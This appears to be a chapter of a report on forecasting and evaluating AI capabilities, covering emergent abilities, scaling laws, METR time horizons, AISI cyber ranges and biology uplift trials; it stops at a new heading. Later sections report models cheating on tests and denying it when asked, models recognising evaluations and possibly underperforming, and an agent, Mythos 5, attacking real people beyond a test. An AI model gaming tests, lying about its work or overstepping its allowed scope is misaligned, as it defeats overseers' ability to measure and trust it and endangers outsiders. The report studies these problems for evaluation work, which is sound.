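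The trend itself was misleading on another task, Hindsight Neglect, in which the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking. For example, if a person takes a bet with a 90 percent chance of losing $100 and a 10 percent chance of winning $20, and happens to win, the right answer is still that the bet was a bad one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the prompt begins with several solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so the model can wrongly learn to judge a bet by its outcome.

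Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the decline. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still. OpenAI listed this among the capabilities that "remain hard to predict".

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, the score stays near chance as models grow and then rises steeply. They collected dozens of examples, measuring training computation in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic:

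| Ability | Models | Training computation when it appeared | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 540 billion |

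These thresholds do not carry over from one family of models to another. On a similar arithmetic test, GPT-3 models began to succeed at about 2 × 10^22 operations, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23. The threshold also depends on the training method. Training LaMDA models to write out their working began to help with eight-digit addition at only 9 × 10^19 operations.

The word-meaning task shows how performance that stays flat as models grow can mislead experts. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design was the cause and suggested training a different kind of model of similar size. PaLM later succeeded without such a redesign, using about eight times as much computation as GPT-3.

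### Whether the metric creates the jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a problem takes L steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the answer counts only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, then:

chance of success = p^L

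For a problem with 20 steps, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

On a task that requires 20 correct steps in a row, a model that improves from 80 to 90 percent accuracy per step still succeeds only 12 percent of the time. If the next model reaches 99 percent per step, it succeeds 82 percent of the time, although accuracy per step has risen by about as much as before.

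Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of scoring the whole answer as right or wrong, the models improved smoothly with size. When they used many more test questions, they found that even the small models got some answers fully right. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in ability in image-recognition networks by scoring them more harshly, for example by giving credit only if a network classified several images in a row correctly.

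Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics. This figure is weaker evidence than the experiments because it depends on how often researchers used those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues also say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

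Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument. On six of their tasks, the loss improved as small models got larger, even while the scores stayed near chance. But this did not help them predict when the scores would start to rise.

A smoother metric does not always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined models at successive points in training, using two large sets of multiple-choice questions. It measured the probability each model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually. The probability still began to climb only once the model's pre-training loss fell below a certain level. This is evidence against the claim that the choice of metric fully explains the jumps. If the same threshold holds for the next model, forecasters could use its predicted loss to estimate when the ability will appear.

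Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict because a forecaster has to predict the probability a model will give each wrong answer as well as the right one, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30 percent scores a point if the other three options have 25, 25 and 20 percent, but not if one of them has 50 percent.

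### Why the jump still matters to users

A different metric can explain a jump, but it does not change what a user can do with the model. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, and an attempt to break into a computer network can fail at any step. For someone defending that network, a rise in the attacker's success rate from 12 to 82 percent is a real change.

The forecaster could predict the accuracy per step and then convert it into a success rate for the whole task, but the conversion magnifies small errors. If the forecast is 97 percent per step, give or take two points, the success rate could be anywhere from 36 to 82 percent on a 20-step task and from 0.6 to 37 percent on a 100-step task. The formula, p^L, also assumes that steps are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. Mistakes tend to cluster in hard problems, and a model may correct some of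 them, so the real success rate can be well above p^L.

Researchers often learn little from testing small models on the full task. The rule for weapon trials also applies to failures, so a model that fails 100 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 3 percent. On a 20-step task, a model with 80 percent accuracy per step and one with 50 percent could both easily score zero out of 100, although the first is much closer to success.

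### Methods for predicting task scores

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that researchers could not yet tell whether new methods would make emergent abilities easier to forecast, and that "they disagree on how unpredictable these capability leaps truly are". Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for both the error on each token and success on the whole task. The error may fall predictably even when success does not rise predictably.

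A common approach is to predict the model's loss from the amount of computation used in training, then use a second curve to predict its task score from the loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) lists several versions of this approach and concludes that reliable prediction of task scores "remains a challenge".

A forecaster can also use models that others have already trained. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 models on six tests. Using models from one period, they fitted a curve that estimates, for each amount of pre-training computation, the score that only 2 percent of post-trained models exceed. They then checked the curve against models from the next three months.

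On four of the six tests, the share of new models scoring below the line was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On a test of hard mathematics, new models kept scoring above the line because developers were getting better results from the same amount of pre-training.

Zhang and colleagues checked the curve only within the range of computation that earlier models had covered, so their results are weaker evidence about larger models than they may seem. Across all six tests, the curve's average calibration error was 2.2 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for a flat line that ignored computation.

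*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get useful scores from models that would otherwise score zero, by giving each model part of the solution, for example by showing the solution with some words hidden. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one series of models scored near zero without help until training reached 10^22 operations. With half the solution's words visible, models trained with 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7 percent.

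They then fitted one S-shaped curve to accuracy as a function of both computation and help, and used it to forecast how accurate a large model would be without help. For example, if showing half of the solution raises scores as much as using 1,000 times more computation, a small model's score with half of the solution suggests what a model with 1,000 times the computation would score without help.

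One forecasting method gives models hints when testing them. In one version, a stronger model that can see the solution influences each token of the answer. Using models trained on at most 10^20 operations, this version predicted the score of a model trained on 10^23 to within 3 percentage points. The true score was 25.9 percent, and a standard scaling law missed it by 13 points. Across several families of models and three tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

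This is a large improvement, but van Adrichem and colleagues were forecasting models that already existed, whereas OpenAI registered its HumanEval forecasts before GPT-4 was finished. The hints in van Adrichem and colleagues' method also depend on a worked solution or a stronger model to guide the answer, so it would be hard to use them to forecast when a model will solve a problem that no one has solved yet.

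In 2024 Charlie Snell, Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed predicting emergent abilities by fine-tuning small models, which means training them further on a particular task. Fine-tuning can lift a small model's score above zero, but the forecaster still has to work out how much larger a model would need to be to do the task without fine-tuning.

*Before They Can Solve* (2026), from researchers at NVIDIA and two American universities, studies AI agents that write software over many steps. Many base models cannot reliably issue the commands such an agent needs, so they fail whatever their potential. The researchers instead evaluated base models using records of successful work by post-trained agents. All three measures ranked ten base models in nearly the same order as the scores of their post-trained versions. A good ranking helps a company choose which model to develop, but it does not predict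 how high that model will score.

### Warning signs during training

Chance can also make small models a poor guide to larger ones. Each training run starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes tasks on which models of the same size either succeed reliably or fail entirely, depending on the seed. Larger models succeed more often. If 30 percent of runs at some size learn a task, a developer who trains three models of that size has about a one-in-three chance of seeing only failures. The developer may then train just one large model, and its result also depends partly on the seed.

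A developer can watch for signs of emerging abilities inside a large model as it trains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, notes that ordinary extrapolation fails for individual abilities because of sudden changes during training. It describes how researchers instead forecast specific behaviours, such as whether a model will memorise a given passage, from smaller models or from the large model's own early training.

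In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested such a warning sign for one well-understood mechanism, the induction head, which lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. If a story has mentioned "Ada Finch", for example, the model can predict "Finch" the next time it reads "Ada". In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) explains that a previous-token head, which links each token to the one before it, forms first. The induction head then uses these links to find what followed "Ada" earlier and copy it.

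Howe trained 30 small models on an artificial language and raised an alarm when the previous-token head reached a set strength. The ability to copy patterns appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier. A rule based on the loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on new models. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten runs of one test and nine of ten in another.

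Howe also built models that could not develop the mechanism, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. None of the 18 runs with these models produced a false alarm. By the rule for weapon trials, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15 percent.

Howe found a more serious weakness with a harder test. He designed a language in which the previous-token head was useful in its own right, so it would form even in models that could never develop an induction head. The alarm was wrong in all ten runs of such models. An alarm that also required some early copying behaviour gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs across both kinds of language. As with the Mark 14 torpedo, more trials under the original conditions would not have revealed the fault.

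Howe lists several obstacles to using the method on leading models:

- The experiments covered one ability in models with two layers, while most abilities that worry developers have no known warning sign.
- A company that trains one very large model has no similar runs without the ability, so it cannot measure false alarms.
- Changing the training settings changed the length of the warning. Howe therefore switched to a proportional rule, in which the ability appears at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, and this held in all five runs of a further test.

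If the same proportion held for an ability that appeared on day 90 of a large run, the developer would have about two weeks' notice. That might be enough to prepare tests or safeguards, but it would come too late to affect the decision to start the run.

### Reinforcement learning and computation at answer time

In 2023, pre-training was a reasonable basis for forecasting a model's test scores. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did as well on average in multiple-choice exams before post-training as after it. By 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, improvements increasingly came from post-training and from letting models use more computation to answer. They note that GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, though it probably took less computation to train. A forecast based only on training computation would have ranked GPT-4.5 higher.

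Zhang and colleagues found that base models score close to the best post-trained models with the same pre-training on tests of knowledge. In mathematics and instruction following, base models score far below those post-trained models, so a forecast based on pre-training is much less useful in these areas.

Reinforcement learning can also add a threshold. If a base model solves a type of problem once in 100 attempts, the developer can reward that success and make it more common, but if the model never solves it, there is no success to reward. Two base models with almost the same loss could therefore gain very different amounts from the same reinforcement learning.

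Computation at answer time is even harder to include in a forecast, because people choose the amount after training. A model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, or make many attempts. If it solves a problem in 5 percent of independent attempts, and a program can check each answer, it has a 92 percent chance of solving the problem within 50 attempts. A forecast of whether a model can solve such a problem means little unless it specifies the number of attempts.

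Developers can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. An analyst who judges a rival's model by the computation used to train it could therefore badly underestimate its abilities.

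## Measuring an AI model before its release

Once a developer has trained an AI model, it can test the model's abilities directly instead of inferring them from smaller models. Because a model is a set of files, testers can copy it, run the copies side by side, return each one to the same starting point and give it thousands of different tasks. Most weapons can't be tested this way; a live torpedo shot, for example, destroys the torpedo.

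These trials are also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a median cost of $168 for a simulated attack on a well-protected company network with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, 59 runs would cost about $10,000, whereas 59 live shots with the Mark 14 torpedo would have cost $9.4 million. An AI developer can therefore usually afford enough trials to learn how often a model succeeds. The harder parts are choosing tasks that matter, getting the model to do its best and deciding what the score means.

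### From a threat to a decision

Developers test their own models before release, and some also give outside testers early access. Two of the best-known outside testers are METR, an American non-profit organisation, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. An evaluation usually goes through six steps:

1. The testers name a threat or a use. They might ask whether a criminal could use the model to take over a company's network.
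2. They choose or build tasks that bear on the question, from short hacking puzzles to an attack on a whole simulated network.
3. They try to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. They write prompts, set a budget of tokens, and build a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. They may also use a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests.
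4. They run the model many times and score the results, often with a program that checks whether the model reached the goal.
5. They compare the scores with a threshold, a level of ability that the developer has decided would call for stronger precautions.
6. The developer releases the model, adds safeguards, limits who can use it or holds it back.

An error at any step carries through to the decision. For example, if the testers set too small a token budget in step 3, the model may fail in step 4 and stay below the threshold in step 5, so the developer may release it without safeguards it needs.

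### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure of a model's ability, the 50 percent time horizon. This is the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

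METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays experts in software, machine learning and computer security to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set. Keeping the two sets apart prevents METR from tailoring the harness to the tasks that count. It then fits a curve to the results:

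chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β × (log2 h − log2 t)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, x is zero and the chance is 50 percent. Doubling t lowers x by β.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures are enough to calculate β. A chance of 80 percent requires an x of ln 4, or 1.39. It takes 3.42 doublings to get from 27 minutes to 289, so β is 1.39 ÷ 3.42, or about 0.41. Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third. The same curve gives a chance of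 success for any length of task:

| Time a person needs | Claude Opus 4.5's chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The curve is shallow, so a model with a horizon of nearly five hours can still fail many tasks that take a person an hour. The 50 percent horizon was a record when METR published it, but The Decoder notes that the 80 percent horizon was about the same as older models'. Someone who needed reliable work therefore gained much less than the record suggested. The top row also shows why METR does not report a 99 percent horizon. Measuring it would require many extremely short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result.

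The chance of success is an average over different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again on the same task would therefore often give the same result, and a user would learn more from trying it on their particular task than from the average.

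### How much the tasks affect the horizon

The 95 percent range for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was initially about 2 to 21 hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its task set, increasing the total from 170 to 228 tasks and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On the new set, the model's estimated horizon rose to 320 minutes, and the range narrowed to about 3 to 12 hours.

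Other estimates changed more, with GPT-5's horizon rising by 55 percent and that of one version of GPT-4 falling by 57 percent. The models had not changed, and METR attributes the differences mainly to the new tasks and chance. The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. A horizon therefore describes a model's performance on a particular set of tasks, and comparing horizons from different sets can be misleading.

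The times that people need for the tasks are uncertain too. METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It thinks its times are probably too long, because its experts lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people.

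Witkin's objection to the sample affects the length of the horizon more than its growth. If every human completion time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error differed between short and long tasks, which is possible because METR relies more on estimates for the long ones.

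### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tests models' hacking ability partly by having them attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. Its range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from a first look around a company's network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 runs.

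The difference between three and six successes in ten runs could easily be luck, because a gap at least that large could appear about a quarter of the time even if the two versions were equally able. AISI has stronger evidence of improvement from a second range, Cooling Tower, which the newer version completed in three of ten runs and the earlier one could not complete.

A real improvement could also have been small at each step. If the 32 steps were independent, a model would need to get each one right 96.3 percent of the time to finish three runs in ten, and 98.4 percent of the time to finish six. AISI therefore also counts the steps each model completes. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

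These ranges had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs for the two newer models.

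| Range | Model | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

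By the rule for weapon trials, twelve successes in a row put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions above about 78 percent. But the conditions were easier than AISI had intended. A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no passwords. AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature for technical reasons, and nobody was defending the network.

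AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable for the work the models did inside the network, since a larger budget or a better harness could only have improved their results. It is less clear for the whole attack, because a setup error let the models skip breaking into the network. AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network.

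### What counts as crossing a threshold

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for hacking. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

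As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, according to the safety report it published with the model. In August it said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. It classified the model as Critical in *Path to Astra* on September 1 and began releasing it to a limited set of customers two days later.

The seven months between the two classifications are a poor measure of how fast hacking ability grew. OpenAI applied the High label before it was sure that a model had reached that level, so the real interval could have been shorter. The labels also don't indicate how far above a threshold a model is.

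Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies also added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The rule a developer follows can matter as much as the quality of its tests. A poor test leads to more caution if the developer adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule out danger, but to less if it waits for proof that a model is dangerous.

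Imprecise measurement makes some thresholds hard to apply. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026, including results from unreleased models. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the study, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. But the two ends of METR's range could call for very different precautions.

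### When models outgrow the tests

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it cannot. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Estimates had become very imprecise even below that limit. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours had a range of 5 to 66 hours. It was therefore impossible to tell whether progress had sped up or the estimate was too high.

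AISI ran into the same problem with its short hacking tasks. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. Even with this limit, Mythos Preview always completed the six tasks that take experts at least eight hours. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

Harder tests take time and money to build. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and the first models to complete it did so the first time AISI used it. Comparing the model with human experts also becomes expensive, so running the model may be the cheapest part of the evaluation. At $150 an hour, paying one expert to attempt a task that takes a month of full-time work would cost about $24,000, and some experts would fail.

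METR published new results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes them as evidence that models' abilities are becoming harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). One task was to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

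These tasks remain useful tests for longer as models improve, but people have to judge the results, which is slower and more subjective than checking them with a program. A weak result on them doesn't invalidate a strong result on a hacking range, where a program can confirm that the model has taken over the network.

METR has also tried a measure without a fixed maximum score. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI model and human experts would achieve the same improvement. The model gives better value only below that amount. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about $2,500 for each one-percent gain in speed. The six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the best two improved the speed by about 1 and 1.5 percent.

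Contestants can keep looking for a faster method, so the contest is less likely than a fixed list of tasks to run out of room for improvement. But METR's estimate of the human effort is very uncertain because it is based on interviews with two contributors and on an AI model's estimate of the work involved.

### Cheating and the scoring rule

A model can sometimes get a high score without doing the task as intended. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. METR calculated the model's 50 percent horizon under three scoring rules:

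| How METR scored cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because METR has few long tasks. When it left out the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Counting cheating on a test as failure, as METR usually does, underrates a model that could have solved the task without cheating, while counting it as success overrates a model that only found an answer that would not exist in real work. Cheating is harder to distinguish from real ability in hacking tests, because finding a flaw in the testers' software takes some of the same skill as finding one in a company's.

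METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, based on other test scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. METR therefore relied partly on a trend that the evaluation might have checked.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks and found that all five cheated. Most denied it when asked. METR says that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the difference between models may come from the test.

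### Errors in the tests

Some tests are faulty. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 and updated 53, including 40 that it redefined. It made most of these changes because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring program contained errors.

Such errors can push a score either way. A loophole makes a model look more able than it is, as did the setup error in Zero Energy. A scoring program that rejects correct answers has the opposite effect, which matters most for the best models. If the program rejects every answer to 10 of 100 tasks, a model that can solve half of the tasks, including half of those 10, scores 45 percent instead of 50. A model that can solve all of them scores 90 percent instead of 100. Anyone who doesn't know about the errors may conclude that progress has stalled just below the maximum.

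Testers can find these faults by reading the records of individual runs. METR uses programs to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. This is one reason an evaluation that could in theory take about a day takes at least one to two weeks.

### What a failed test proves

If a model succeeds on a sound test without cheating, the testers know it has the ability, but if it fails, they know only that it did not succeed with the prompts, tools and budget they gave it.

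The harness alone can make a large difference to a model's score. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working text. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published both results on the same day in September 2026. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the higher score is more relevant to judging what the model can do with the best tools available.

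Harness effects are sometimes smaller. METR ran five models on its original tasks with two harnesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was 56 minutes with one and 59 with the other, while o3's was 94 and 78. Two of the five models did significantly better with the older harness.

A model's measured ability also depends on its token budget. With AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved only five of the six longest hacking tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too. On the cyber range The Last Ones, models were still improving at 100 million tokens, the most AISI tried, so the results did not show how well they could do with more.

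More runs cannot correct for poor elicitation. A model that fails all 100 runs with one harness might still succeed half the time with a better one.

Testers can allow for improvements after release by setting the threshold for action below the level that worries them. If a horizon of 16 hours would be dangerous, and users might double a model's horizon with better tools after its release, the developer should act when the model reaches a horizon of 8 hours in testing. Choosing this margin requires a forecast of how much users will improve the model, and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that the margin may need to be large.

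A result also applies only to the version tested. AISI drew this lesson from the two versions of Mythos Preview, which had the same name but different scores.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a weapon on a test range, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, because it can sometimes recognize a test from the files, instructions or network around it. This ability is called evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

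Evaluation awareness could distort a test in two ways. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability, which would make a failure even less informative. Or it might follow rules more carefully during a test than it would with a customer, which would make it look safer than it is. Neither the cheating results nor METR's findings show that a model hid an ability, and a model that cheats is normally trying to raise its score.

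Testers can look for evaluation awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's full written reasoning, and METR found that the model often reasoned about the test environment. METR praised OpenAI for not training the model to avoid suspicious statements in its reasoning, because such training could teach it to hide its intentions. METR was also somewhat reassured that the model's bad behaviour was so obvious. It wrote that if a future model misbehaved much less, testers would have to consider whether the model had become better behaved or only better at avoiding detection.

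A model can also mistake real use for a test. AISI found this when it studied Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model that had targeted real people during a hacking evaluation. The researchers repeatedly edited the model's summary of its work to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model continued as often as before and wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated. It sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead. AISI called this motivated reasoning, so the model may have said it was in a test as an excuse, without believing it.

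### Tests with real effects

The Mythos 5 case was one of several in 2026 in which AI agents went beyond an evaluation and acted on real people or outside computer systems. AISI had given its agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and in a few runs the agents used it in ways AISI had not intended. The Indian Express reports that the incident caused no real-world harm, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents.

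These agents acted on the real world while testers were still measuring what they could do, even though first use is supposed to come after testing. A developer therefore has to judge how dangerous a model might be before testing it, to decide how securely to run the test.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its work around the end of September, with tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs its tests.

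It ran Zero Energy with no internet connection. This protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker could look up technical documents and download tools. A model that fails on an isolated network might still succeed with internet access.

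## From an AI model's test scores to its effects in use

An AI model's test score, like a weapon's performance on a range, does not determine its effect in use. Researchers can measure part of that effect by comparing people with access to AI to similar people without it. They call the improvement uplift. In studies published in 2026, results ranged from no detectable uplift to an AI raising three times as much money as professional fundraisers.

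### Novices in a biology laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. Such scores led to fears that AI would help untrained people make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models did not have the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

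For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
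|---|---|---|
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction for the core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither measured difference was statistically significant, but only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. AI most likely helped a little, but much less than the benchmark scores suggested.

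AI seems to have helped novices much more with biology tasks on a computer than with physical ones. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI outperformed those with only the internet, and even some experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Hong's participants had access to the same or closely related models, so better models probably do not explain the difference. However, 4.16 and 1.4 are not directly comparable, because the first measures accuracy and the second measures success at physical tasks.

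Part of the explanation is that laboratory work needs skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in Hong's trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. The novices also had trouble getting good answers from the models and recognising bad ones. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group ordered materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to order the right ones.

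The core tasks also required success at several stages in a row. More than two-thirds of the AI group grew the cells, but only one in nineteen completed all three tasks. Help with one stage makes little difference to the final result if most people fail at another.

### Writing code and releasing software

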